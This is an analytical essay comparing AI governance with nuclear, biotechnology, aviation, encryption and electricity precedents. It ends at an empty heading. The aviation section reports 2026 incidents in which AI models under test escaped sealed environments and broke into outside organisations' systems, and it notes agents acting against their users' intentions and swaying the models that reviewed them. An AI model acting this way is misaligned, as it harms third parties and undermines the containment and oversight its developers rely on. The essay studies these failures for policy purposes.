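Daley is more worried about how the difficulties interact. Each extra check reassures one side but may expose something valuable about the other. Limiting that exposure leaves doubts, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more checks. Better AI tools for analysing the records would catch more violations but also let analysts infer more secrets. Nuclear inspectors faced the same conflict between checking and secrecy. The risk from better analysis seems worse for AI, because progress in the technology under inspection also makes the inspectors' tools more intrusive.

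### Rivalry and the Manhattan Project

People who focus on rivalry with a hostile power tend to choose the Manhattan Project as their analogy for AI, and conclude that a government should gather money and talent in secret and build the technology first. In "IV. The Project," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compares people who expect AGI soon to Szilard, who warned early about an atomic bomb and was dismissed. Aschenbrenner expects a consensus to form about AGI, as it did about the bomb, and the government to take charge.

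The American programme succeeded largely because Washington eventually funded it heavily. Ord calculates that it spent about $15 million in its first three years and more than a hundred times as much in the next three. At its peak it employed about 125,000 people and took 0.4% of national income. It also pursued nearly every method at once because nobody knew which would work. In AI, private companies already spend heavily on several approaches and compete for the same researchers, so public money for a government project would probably change less than it did in 1942.

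Rebecca Gibbons, in War on the Rocks, objects to the Manhattan Project framing and recalls that Albert Einstein came to see his part in the project's origins as his biggest regret. In August 1939 he signed a letter, written by Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Nazi Germany might be building a bomb. Germany decided against a full-scale bomb programme in 1942, so for most of the project the Americans were racing a competitor that had dropped out. They could have learned this sooner, but Ord notes with surprise that the Americans and British, whose main motive was fear of a German bomb, seem to have done very little spying on the German programme until late in the war.

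Supporters of a race can answer that nobody in Washington knew this at the time, and that waiting for certainty about Hitler would have been reckless. They can also say that China's progress in AI is easy to see, since its companies publish some of their best models. That is fair evidence of rivalry, but it doesn't show that either government is racing to build AGI. The more useful lesson from the German case is to find out what the rival is doing before deciding how much to risk.

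Secrecy is also part of the nuclear comparison, and Ord's evidence is most detailed here. Soviet agents collected about 10,000 typed pages on the British and American work, and historians often estimate that this sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years. Most of the spies sympathised with communism, and Soviet recruiters found that appeals to the good of the world worked better than money. Secrecy sometimes gave information away. In 1940 Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because the names of well-known physicists and chemists had disappeared from the journals. In 1945 the Americans published an official account of the project and removed one sensitive sentence from the second edition. Soviet readers found the sentence by comparing the two editions line by line.

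Ord expects leaks from an AI project to come within about two months to two years of a breakthrough. He acknowledges that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully and that the circumstances may have been unusual, but he suspects that commitment to open technology could now motivate leakers as communism did then. AI also seems easier to steal. A spy in 1945 passed on drawings from which others still had to build factories, whereas someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the science of AI is more public and international than nuclear science was.

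The length of a lead matters as well. In September 1944 two of Roosevelt's scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. Groves and many officials expected the monopoly to last much longer, and American policy relied on their estimate. The Soviet test came almost exactly four years after Hiroshima. If leads in AI last for months, a strategy of winning first and then negotiating from strength has very little time to work.

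### Deterrence and agreements between rivals

Other people draw the opposite lesson from the Cold War, that bitter rivals can agree to restrain themselves. The usual explanation is mutual vulnerability. Once each superpower was sure it could strike back after a surprise attack, more weapons added little to its safety. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a plateau in strategic value and see no obvious plateau for AI, where a better system might always be worth having.

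Horowitz and Kahn make a related objection. They call the strategic value of nuclear weapons binary, because even an old, crude bomb transforms a country's position, while AI's value is continuous, because it depends on how well a system performs. A treaty that divides states into those with and without the technology would therefore make little sense for AI.

According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the world's stock of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. Governments would have stopped much sooner if they had believed the weapons' value was purely binary. The objection still holds for the 1968 treaty, which depended on a clear difference between having a bomb and not having one. It holds less well for agreements about numbers, such as the missile limits of the 1970s, and these agreements might be a better model for AI.

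The test ban of 1963 was a more modest agreement. Washington and Moscow wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so someone would have to visit suspicious sites. As Daley recounts, Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year and the Americans asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements, not calculations, about how much doubt a government should accept. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the one kind that required visits. An equivalent AI agreement would cover only what outsiders can see without going in, which includes large data centres and their power supplies but not what the computers inside are doing.

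Daley recommends borrowing the nuclear negotiators' methods but not assuming their strategic situation, since the leader in a race that might end in a lasting monopoly has no reason for restraint. An agreement to give each other warning is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. In Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon gives a reason to think it would not. He doubts that AGI could find and destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons, or block all its missiles, because nobody could test such a system realistically and the defender could use decoys or move its forces. If Fearon is right, the United States and China would remain vulnerable to each other whatever happens in AI. Their existing nuclear weapons would then meet the condition that Boudreaux and colleagues attach to the non-proliferation treaty for an AI agreement too.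 But leaders act on what they believe, as Karl Mueller points out in the same collection, and a government that wrongly feared a disarming attack could still strike first.

"Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, takes its name from Cold War deterrence but works differently. Under the proposal, a state that saw a rival close to dominating AI would sabotage the rival's project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. Cold War deterrence threatened retaliation after an attack, whereas this sabotage is meant to prevent something that hasn't happened yet. Its nuclear precedents are the Allied sabotage of German heavy-water production during the war and the Israeli air strikes. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to the secret enrichment programme that inspectors discovered ten years later, although the *Foreign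 Affairs* essay in Minval counts Iraq among the programmes that air strikes destroyed. A strike on a data centre might similarly lead a state to run its next project in secret, though the electricity supply of a very large cluster is harder to hide than a small enrichment plant.

If AI's value is continuous, there is also no clear moment when a rival is about to dominate, so neither side would know when the threat applies. The Cold War threat had an obvious trigger, the launch of missiles. Mueller adds that a victim may not be able to tell who carried out a covert attack, which makes it hard to deter saboteurs by threatening to punish them. Defenders can reply that sabotage can stop a project even if the victim doesn't know who did it. That is true of a single attack, but a threat of sabotage needs an identifiable source to deter anyone.

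Deterrence also relied on governments keeping control of their weapons. Gibbons, in War on the Rocks, uses this to test the nuclear analogy. An American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the heads of AI companies can likewise decide alone to release a model that may harm many people. But presidents are elected and can be impeached by Congress, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while AI executives answer to investors. Nuclear weapons are also kept safe, secure and under control at all times, which the Pentagon calls surety. AI companies make money by distributing their products widely, and in July 2026 AI agents being tested at OpenAI escaped a sealed environment. Gibbons thinks models as dangerous as some experts claim would deserve the same surety, but that it would be much harder to achieve.

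On the first point, a defender of the nuclear model can say that executives lack democratic checks only because legislators haven't imposed any. Private companies have run American nuclear power stations under federal licences for decades. The second point is harder to answer. A company can hold back a new model or share it with a few trusted users, as Anthropic did at first with Claude Mythos 5, but it can do neither once it publishes the weights.

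### Which year to borrow from

The table lists five nuclear episodes that could serve as the precedent for AI, and the condition that seems to have mattered most in each.

| Episode | Lesson for AI | What made the outcome possible | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–45 | Concentrate effort, keep it secret and win | Vast wartime spending by one government | Companies supply the money, and ideas spread quickly |
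| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Full international control is out of reach | One side had a monopoly and the other needed secrecy | Secrecy matters on both sides, but neither has a monopoly |
| IAEA, 1957 | Offer access in return for inspection | A few suppliers held what others wanted | Advanced chips, though open-weight models reduce their value |
| Test ban, 1963 | Ban only what outsiders can detect | Instruments could detect most tests from far away | Data centres are visible, but their work is not |
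| Non-proliferation treaty, 1968 | Limit which states have the technology | Superpowers agreed, and having a bomb was a clear condition | No agreed line between having and not having |

People who call for an "IAEA for AI" usually picture inspectors who check nearly every country's nuclear material. But in the decade after its founding in 1957, the IAEA mostly promoted nuclear power and inspected little. Broad inspections came only after the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty obliged states without nuclear weapons to accept them. An AI agency founded without such a treaty would resemble the early IAEA, and its supporters might wait a decade or more for the powers they have in mind.

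LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI domestically is more urgent than building international frameworks. In 1946 the United States tried to do both at once for atomic energy. Congress was fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should control it while Baruch was negotiating at the United Nations. Zaidi and Dafoe think the overlap harmed the international effort because it divided opinion along party lines and took up the time of the scientists who most strongly supported the plan. This is some evidence for settling domestic rules first, although Zaidi and Dafoe also think the plan would probably have failed anyway.

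Lilienthal later decided that the approach of 1946 had been misguided. According to Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism and World Order*, he explained that atomic energy had not turned out to be what he and the other experts expected when they designed an authority for it. The IAEA began with much weaker powers than that authority would have had, and it lasted partly because states could give it new work, including inspections for a later treaty.

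## Biotechnology, aviation, encryption and electricity examined

People who find nuclear history a poor guide to AI usually propose another technology, such as biotechnology, aviation, encryption or electricity. Each shares a feature with AI, but that feature may not have had much to do with how the technology turned out.

### Biotechnology and the scientists' alarm

In July 1974 a committee of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to stop certain recombinant DNA experiments. They feared, among other things, that modified bacteria might escape and cause cancer. Vermeer recounts that Berg later wrote that all academic and industrial laboratories observed the pause. The following February, about 140 people, including lawyers, journalists and five Soviet scientists, attended the Asilomar conference, which let most of the work resume.

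People pick this case because the scientists raised the alarm themselves, as AI researchers now have. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the explosion of machine intelligence he expects to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

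Biologists raised a similar alarm about editing human embryos, with much less success. By 2013 they had CRISPR-Cas9, a precise tool for changing DNA, and in 2015 leading scientists called for a moratorium on changes that children would inherit. Gene-edited babies were born in 2018 anyway. Vermeer reports that other researchers had known about the work and not stopped it. A court later sentenced the Chinese scientist responsible to three years in prison. When scientists called for a global moratorium in 2019, other leading scientists called the idea unhelpful. The World Health Organization and a group of national academies published criteria for clinical trials instead of plainly recommending a moratorium.

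The two episodes come from the same field and share the feature used to select the analogy, so something else must explain their different results. Vermeer points to the size of the community and the scope of the question. The table also includes frontier AI for comparison.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Embryo editing, 2015–19 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the alarm | Leading researchers | Leading researchers | Staff of leading companies |
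| Who had to agree | A small group of specialists | Many researchers, companies and governments | A few companies, some of them in China |
| What they argued about | Laboratory safety | Safety and ethics | Safety, commerce and military power |
| Money at stake | Little | A lot | Vastly more |
| Who decided when to resume | An international conference | Nobody in particular | Each company for itself |

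The biologists of 1975 also had a practical way to resume their research. They matched precautions to the risk of each experiment, and could use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. AI developers have no equally trusted precaution by which to judge when a pause could end.

With two cases and at least four differences, nobody can tell which difference mattered most. It is also debatable whether the norm against embryo editing failed, since nearly every laboratory seems to have obeyed it. That level of compliance may be enough when one violation affects a few children, but it would not be enough for AI if a single careless developer could do widespread damage.

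People who cite the 1975 Asilomar conference as a success seldom mention that while Soviet scientists were joining the consensus there, their government was secretly setting up a large biological weapons programme that would use the new genetic techniques. The moratorium restrained scientists who published their work, but it is weak evidence about what rival governments will do in secret.

### A moratorium and a delay

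Vermeer concluded in 2024 that a moratorium on AI development would probably fail without agreement on the risks. As evidence, he cited a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which many of its signatories ignored. He added that an incident that made the public starkly aware of catastrophic risk might change this.

In the summer of 2026, after models escaped from test environments at several companies, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had paused its own training. Anthropic slowed parts of its work while it installed real-time monitoring, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to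 January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. He said the delay was mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human intentions and values. No incident had prompted the decision, and the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

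The delay does little to refute Vermeer, because it is not a moratorium. Anthropic's other research continued, and when Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect.

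Outsiders also cannot check it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Its writer still believes the company moved something, because the company's share prospectus had mentioned a delay in October and false statements there carry legal risk. A biologist who broke the 1974 pause would have found it hard to publish the results, but a company can train a model in private without that difficulty.

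The delay does count against the cruder claim that a company in a race will never give up time unless its rivals do. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes six weeks a real concession. Anthropic's position on an industry-wide pause is close to Vermeer's. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, the company said in June that a pause would hold only if the leading companies joined and could credibly show that they had slowed down. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, likewise called in Fortune (2026) for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

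Lifland thinks more restraint is necessary than Amodei does. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States would need an agreement with China, and he favours pausing soon to show that it is serious. Amodei thinks careful choices by developers can make the risks very small. If he is right, a country could do much of the work alone, and the secret Soviet programme would be a less worrying precedent.

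A narrow rule may be the more promising parallel with 1974, when Berg's committee asked biologists to stop only particular experiments. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that if companies kept to such a rule throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants legislators to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. These are medians from one group's model, with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that a small, well-aimed restriction can achieve more than a pause in a single training run.

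### What made flying safe

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposes regulating AI on the model of the Federal Aviation Administration. He compares AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, because all of them are essential to the economy and can kill large numbers of people if badly designed or operated. Qualified outsiders would test models above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Unlike most advocates of an analogy, Amodei also says that his would stop fitting when the most powerful systems come to resemble weapons-grade nuclear material more than aircraft.

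His own list includes a counterexample, cars, which are as essential as aeroplanes and can be as deadly when badly designed. More than a million people die on the world's roads each year, while airlines have years with only a few hundred deaths. The ability to kill many people therefore doesn't explain why flying became so safe. Three practices probably explain much of aviation's safety.

The first is certification. Regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to be so unlikely that it happens about once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer could show this by flying. Even with no failures at all, it would need about three billion hours to be 95% confident, which is roughly 340,000 years for one aircraft. Engineers calculate the figure instead. If three independent systems must all fail to cause a crash, and each fails once in 1,000 hours, then the chance in any given hour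 is:

(1/1,000) × (1/1,000) × (1/1,000) = 1 in 1,000,000,000

The calculation holds only if the three systems fail independently. If a single fault could disable all three once in a million hours, the true failure rate would be about a thousand times higher than calculated. Regulators can make these judgements because engineers understand how metal fatigues and how air flows over a wing, and can test each part separately.

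The second practice is independent investigation. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board leads inquiries into air accidents, takes control of the wreckage and recorders, and can compel evidence. Manufacturers supply engineers to help, but they do not decide what the board examines or publishes. The board is separate from the FAA, so it can also criticise the regulator. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame.

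The third is protected reporting of mistakes that caused no harm. In December 1974 a TWA flight hit a hill near Washington after its crew misunderstood their clearance to descend, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and barely missed the same hill. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn TWA's. The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 and handed it to NASA because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports them promptly.

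All three practices needed favourable conditions. Crashes are impossible to hide, so everyone knows when the system has failed. Pilots die in the accidents they cause, and frightened passengers stop buying tickets from every airline, which gives companies a reason to share what they learn. The industry asked for federal regulation in the 1920s because it thought the public would not fly without it. The system works less well where interests diverge. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. Amodei's proposal would allow private organisations to test AI models under government supervision, which could create a similar conflict if developers chose and paid their own testers.

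### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic and Meta then reported that their models had entered other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and Google reported the same in September, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The reported consequences were limited. Most of what a system modelled on aviation would have required did not happen.

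| Aviation practice | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Test flights keep to open water or thinly populated areas | Tests reached the open internet, some through a configuration error |
| Operators must report accidents at once | Reporting was voluntary, and Google disclosed its May incidents after a newspaper asked |
| Staff can report near misses to a neutral body | OpenAI staff saw warning signs in May, and the public learned of the problem in July |
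| An independent board runs the investigation | OpenAI set the terms for the outside researchers it invited |
| A fault in shared equipment leads to a warning for all operators | Several companies found similar failures separately |

Certification before release would not have prevented these incidents, because they happened while the companies were still testing the models. The closer aviation counterpart is the rule about where pilots may fly an unproven aircraft. The companies had also switched off the models' usual safeguards, as is standard when measuring what a model can do, so containment depended largely on isolation from the internet. An aviation engineer would have wanted a second barrier that a single mistake could not remove along with the first.

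Early reporting might have helped more. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an OpenAI team noticed in late May that models under test had found a way onto the internet. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. The parallel with 1974 is close, since one organisation had seen a failure that others might have looked for in their own tests.

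Some evidence suggests that other developers would have checked their own tests if OpenAI had warned them earlier. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and reported three breaches nine days later. Some dated from April, according to Gallagher, Manson and Robertson's *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*. A warning from OpenAI in May would have come too late to prevent those, but the affected organisations could have learned of them much sooner.

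The incidents at different companies also seem to have had a common cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four breaches, all in tests built by the same outside partner. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent* identifies the partner as Irregular, which was also testing Meta's model when a configuration error gave the model internet access. Aviation regulators can order every airline to inspect a part that has failed on one aircraft, but AI has no authority that could have told all of Irregular's customers to check their tests.

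Outside researchers did investigate, but on the companies' terms. OpenAI let three researchers from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, study the Hugging Face breach at its headquarters. They had six days there and examined in detail only one week of the two months of activity, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The researchers said their view of the incident changed in big ways during those six days. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thinks the part they couldn't examine may have mattered more. OpenAI says the collaboration set an important precedent, and by the industry's earlier standards it probably did.

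Other outside reviews have depended on similar permission. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their work for METR but did neither. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerned the speed of the company's research, not a safety incident. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Aircraft makers also have trade secrets, but investigators see them because the law obliges the companies to cooperate.

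### How far aviation's conditions hold for AI

An airliner crash is hard to miss, but an AI breach can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's earliest known breach happened in January 2026, and the company found it in August, while preparing records for METR. Its first search had missed the tests involved. A law requiring companies to report incidents would achieve little unless it also required them to look for incidents.

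AI developers can keep a fuller record than a flight recorder does, because they can store everything a model wrote during a test. After finding the fourth breach, Anthropic searched about 481 million records, used its own model to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other case as serious. But investigators need AI to read that much text, and METR's chief scientist said that the models it used were often swayed by the reasoning of the agents they were examining, a problem that doesn't arise when investigators examine the wreckage of a plane.

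Known physics is the condition AI lacks most clearly. Engineers can calculate the strength of a wing under loads they haven't tried, but nobody can yet do the equivalent for a model's behaviour. Three breaches in 141,000 test runs is about one in 47,000, and at that rate a trial of 1,000 similar runs would have had a 98% chance of finding none. The breaches were surely much more frequent among the runs that really had internet access, so the measured rate depends heavily on conditions that testers didn't know they were creating. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warned that mature methods could take decades. He advised companies to adopt rough commitments early and keep revising them, but said nobody should mistake these for the risk management of older industries. That advice still seems sound, and it means that a certificate for an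 AI model would offer much less assurance than one for an aircraft.

Shared interest is only partly present in AI. The organisations that suffered in 2026 were outsiders, not the developers' own staff or customers, so the incentive is weaker than a pilot's. But many of the companies' employees have shown they want stricter rules, and a public scandal at one company affects trust in all of them. Aviation's reporting system would suit these employees if someone other than their employer received the reports. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has already proposed part of this system, in which companies log incidents systematically and independent researchers lead investigations into the worst. The article also reports that METR documented 44 cases earlier in 2026 of agents acting against their users' intentions.

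### Encryption and the attempt to stop it spreading

Encryption products scramble information so that only someone with the right key can read it. People compare them with AI because both are intangible and dual-use, and usually conclude that export controls on AI software would fail too.

Until the 1970s the American government had encryption almost to itself. Then academics funded by the National Science Foundation invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first exchanging a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried and failed to get the foundation to stop funding such research. According to Vermeer, it then warned a professional association of engineers that a conference on the subject would break arms export rules. After press coverage and congressional hearings, the agency began talking openly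 with academics in 1979, and the two sides agreed on a limited form of review.

For the next two decades the government classified encryption as a munition. Companies could not sell strong products abroad without an exemption, such as one for products that reserved a spare key for the authorities. In the 1990s the usual export limit was a 40-bit key, which has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A computer that tries a billion a second could try them all in about 18 minutes. Each additional bit doubles the work, so the same computer would need about 10²² years to try every 128-bit key.

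Banks, hospitals and online shops soon needed strong encryption, and foreign companies could sell it to them. A 1996 National Academies report concluded that wider use would do more good than harm. Courts also began to treat software as speech, and within a few years the government had removed most of the controls.

The controls failed chiefly because they tried to contain knowledge that was already public and easy to use. Anyone could write the software from the published mathematics. Supporters of the encryption program PGP, for example, printed its source code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers abroad scanned it back into a computer. The program had both military and commercial uses, which explains why people argued about the controls but not why the controls failed. Music companies had a similar problem with copied songs, which have no military use.

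Vermeer warns policymakers to be wary of any scheme that depends on controlling the distribution of software or model weights. The warning fits published weights well but fits badly for weights that a company keeps secret. A competent programmer could rebuild an encryption product from a textbook, whereas someone who has read every paper about a frontier model would still need a fortune in chips to train one. Secret weights are easy to copy, though. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second office connection could transfer in a little over two hours. Protecting these weights is more like guarding an encryption key, which governments and banks do every day, than controlling the distribution of software. Anthropic gave protection of its weights as a reason for its delay, and the failure of the export controls is no argument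 against that reason.

Vermeer thinks the controls very probably slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, although determined users still got it. Controls on AI that hindered only casual users would be of some use if most of the harm came from large numbers of casual criminals, but if it came from a hostile government or a skilled terrorist group, they would fail to stop the people they were aimed at, as the NSA's did.

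The clearest warning from encryption is about side effects. The weak versions made for export stayed in common standards, and in 2023 engineers were still finding the resulting security holes in radios that emergency services use. American companies also lost sales to foreign ones. A recent case looks similar, though company policies rather than export rules seem to have caused it. Gallagher and colleagues report that when Hugging Face was dealing with the breach in July, it could not rely on an American model and turned to a Chinese open-weight one. Restrictions that keep a tool from attackers may also keep it from defenders, who can then turn to a foreign supplier.

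The National Academies' conclusion depended on the fact that encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. Wider use therefore made ordinary people safer, even though it also helped criminals and spies. An AI model that finds weaknesses in software can help both attackers and defenders, and nobody knows which side would gain more from wide distribution. Anyone who cites encryption to argue for publishing all model weights needs evidence about AI to settle that question.

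### Electricity and the long wait

Critics of the nuclear analogy often recommend electricity instead. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, in *Engines of Power* (2021), argue that scholars of military power pay too much attention to single weapons. They study electricity as the leading example of a general-purpose technology, one that improves many other technologies across the economy. They find that its effect on armies was broad, slow and mostly indirect, because it came through civilian industry. They expect AI to favour countries with a strong AI industry, and not simply whichever country invents the most impressive system.

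In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society without escaping human control. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products with them, and both from the slow process of organisations changing their habits to use those products. Since the last step takes decades, they think governments will have time to adapt, and should focus on making society resilient instead of trying to stop the technology spreading.

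Factories were slow to benefit from electricity. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories at the end of the century, and took about another twenty years to reach half. Early adopters replaced their steam engine with one large motor and gained little, because the motor still turned a long shaft that drove every machine through belts. Large gains came once owners gave each machine its own motor, which let them rearrange the building around the order of production. They also had to retrain workers and managers.

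The electricity analogy also rests on one shared feature, that electricity and AI are both general-purpose. It also involves a mild form of selection on the outcome. Electricity is the textbook example of a general-purpose technology partly because its benefits were so wide and so slow to arrive, so anyone who starts from that example will tend to find the same pattern. The two technologies otherwise have little in common. AI systems can make plans and break into companies' computer systems, and electrical equipment can do neither.

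Even so, the comparison has a better defence than most, because general usefulness plausibly causes the delay. A technology with many uses has to be adapted to each one separately, through trial and error. Economists have found similar delays with steam power and computers, so the argument does not depend on a single case. It therefore comes much closer to meeting Bartha's two requirements than the short argument for an "IAEA for AI" does.

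It is uncertain whether general usefulness will slow AI down in the same way. Part of electricity's delay came from wiring every building, and AI can use wires that already exist. More of the delay came from redesigning work, which AI may be able to help with. Amodei notes that in four years AI models have gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believes that AI itself accounts for much of the change, whereas electric motors did not design better electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that AI companies are the easiest customers for AI, since they understand it, write software and can change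 their procedures quickly. A hospital can do none of these things as easily and might still take decades to adopt AI.

The reply is reasonable for benefits, but harms can come before adoption. A country grows richer from electricity only when thousands of firms learn to use it, whereas one model in one test can break into another organisation's computers. None of the 2026 breaches that companies reported from their own tests required a customer to reorganise anything. Someone who thinks AI is a normal technology can fairly answer that these were ordinary security failures with ordinary remedies and limited damage. But the history of factory motors is not evidence for or against that answer, which is a claim about how bad such failures can get.

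### Dropping the shared feature

One way to test each lesson is to set aside the feature that suggested the case and see whether there is still reason to believe the lesson.

The Asilomar lesson changes the most. Scientists also raised the alarm about embryo editing, so their alarm doesn't explain why the Asilomar pause held. The remaining lesson is that a pause can hold when it covers a short list of experiments, involves few people and has an agreed way to end. Frontier AI has few developers but lacks the other two conditions, which governments and companies could supply. They don't have the same control over the sums of money involved or the rivalry with China.

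Encryption supports a narrower and more reliable lesson, that governments struggle to contain anything people already have and can easily copy, whether or not it has a military use. This applies to open-weight models but not to models whose weights are secret. The lesson from electricity holds because other general-purpose technologies support it, but it concerns how quickly economies and armies change. It gives a regulator no reason to expect warning before an accident.

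The aviation analogy fails for certification, which depended on physics that has no counterpart yet in AI. Independent investigation and protected reporting need only failures to learn from and an investigator who has the power to examine them and whom the people involved can trust. They can therefore work outside aviation, even in an industry that does not call itself safety-critical.

The electrical industry had a similar institution. In 1894 American fire insurers began funding a laboratory to test electrical equipment, which became Underwriters Laboratories. Electrical goods were not a safety-critical industry in the modern sense, but the insurers had a reason to fund testing because they paid for the fires. AI developers would face similar pressure if somebody had to pay for the breaches their models cause.

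## Checks for whether a case fits, tried on the climate panel model

Setting aside the feature that suggested a case is one way to test a lesson from history. Neustadt and May set out a fuller routine in *Thinking in Time* and taught it to officials at Harvard. The official starts by sorting beliefs about the present into known, unclear and presumed. In the swine flu decision, officials knew about the four infected recruits and were unsure whether the virus was still spreading, and some presumed that 1918 would repeat itself.

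The official then lists how any past case that somebody mentions is like and unlike the present one, and traces the problem back to its beginning before discussing what to do about it. The last step is to ask what new facts, arriving by what date, would overturn what people presume. This question is named after Russell Alexander, an adviser who got no answer when he raised it in 1976.

The routine fits on one sheet of paper, so it suits a busy official. But it starts only after someone has proposed a case, so it does little to stop famous cases from crowding out better ones.

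According to the Oxford Martin School, Julia Morse has offered a framework for deciding if, when and how to borrow from past institutions. It helps to keep those decisions separate, because someone can reject an institution as a model and still copy one of its methods. Morse's book is about the Financial Action Task Force, which pushes countries to pass stricter laws against terrorist financing by publicly listing those that fail to comply with its standards. An AI body could keep a similar list without copying anything else, but the list would work only if somebody treated the listed countries or companies differently, as banks do with countries on the Task Force's list.

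### A workshop that paired history with foresight

*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a different use of the past. In June 2024, RAND and the Long Run Institute brought 12 people to Washington for a day, including business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress. They practised backcasting, which means starting from a desirable future and working out how the world could have got there.

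Two groups each received a scenario for 2045. In one scenario, an AI tool gathers public opinion so that billions of people can vote directly on decisions. In the other, people with and without AI implants live in harmony. The groups spent the morning explaining how their scenario came about. Over lunch they heard three historical case studies, on machines that displaced workers, the slow gains and stock market bubbles that followed inventions such as electricity, and the American monopolies of the late nineteenth century. In the afternoon they revised their explanations.

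The morning discussions mostly criticised the scenarios. The afternoon discussions were broader and covered how twentieth-century institutions might need to change and why governments lack the expertise to regulate AI. Lempert and colleagues think the history helped cause this shift, but say they did not formally evaluate it.

There are other possible causes. A group will probably move on to something else after an hour of finding faults in a scenario. The participants had also received the case studies before the workshop, so the history could have influenced the morning's discussion too. Some of them worried afterwards about monopolies, the subject of one case study, but one group had already complained that morning about large technology companies monopolising AI tools.

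The workshop also shows that people can draw conflicting lessons from one case. Some participants said regulation had killed innovation in the railways, while others blamed the unions, and different lessons appealed to people from different professions. The organisers had chosen the cases for their potential relevance to AI, and all three concerned general-purpose technologies, so participants didn't have to consider a case without that feature. Lempert and colleagues suggest that future workshops survey participants before and after, and give the case studies to only some groups. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

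### An ordered list

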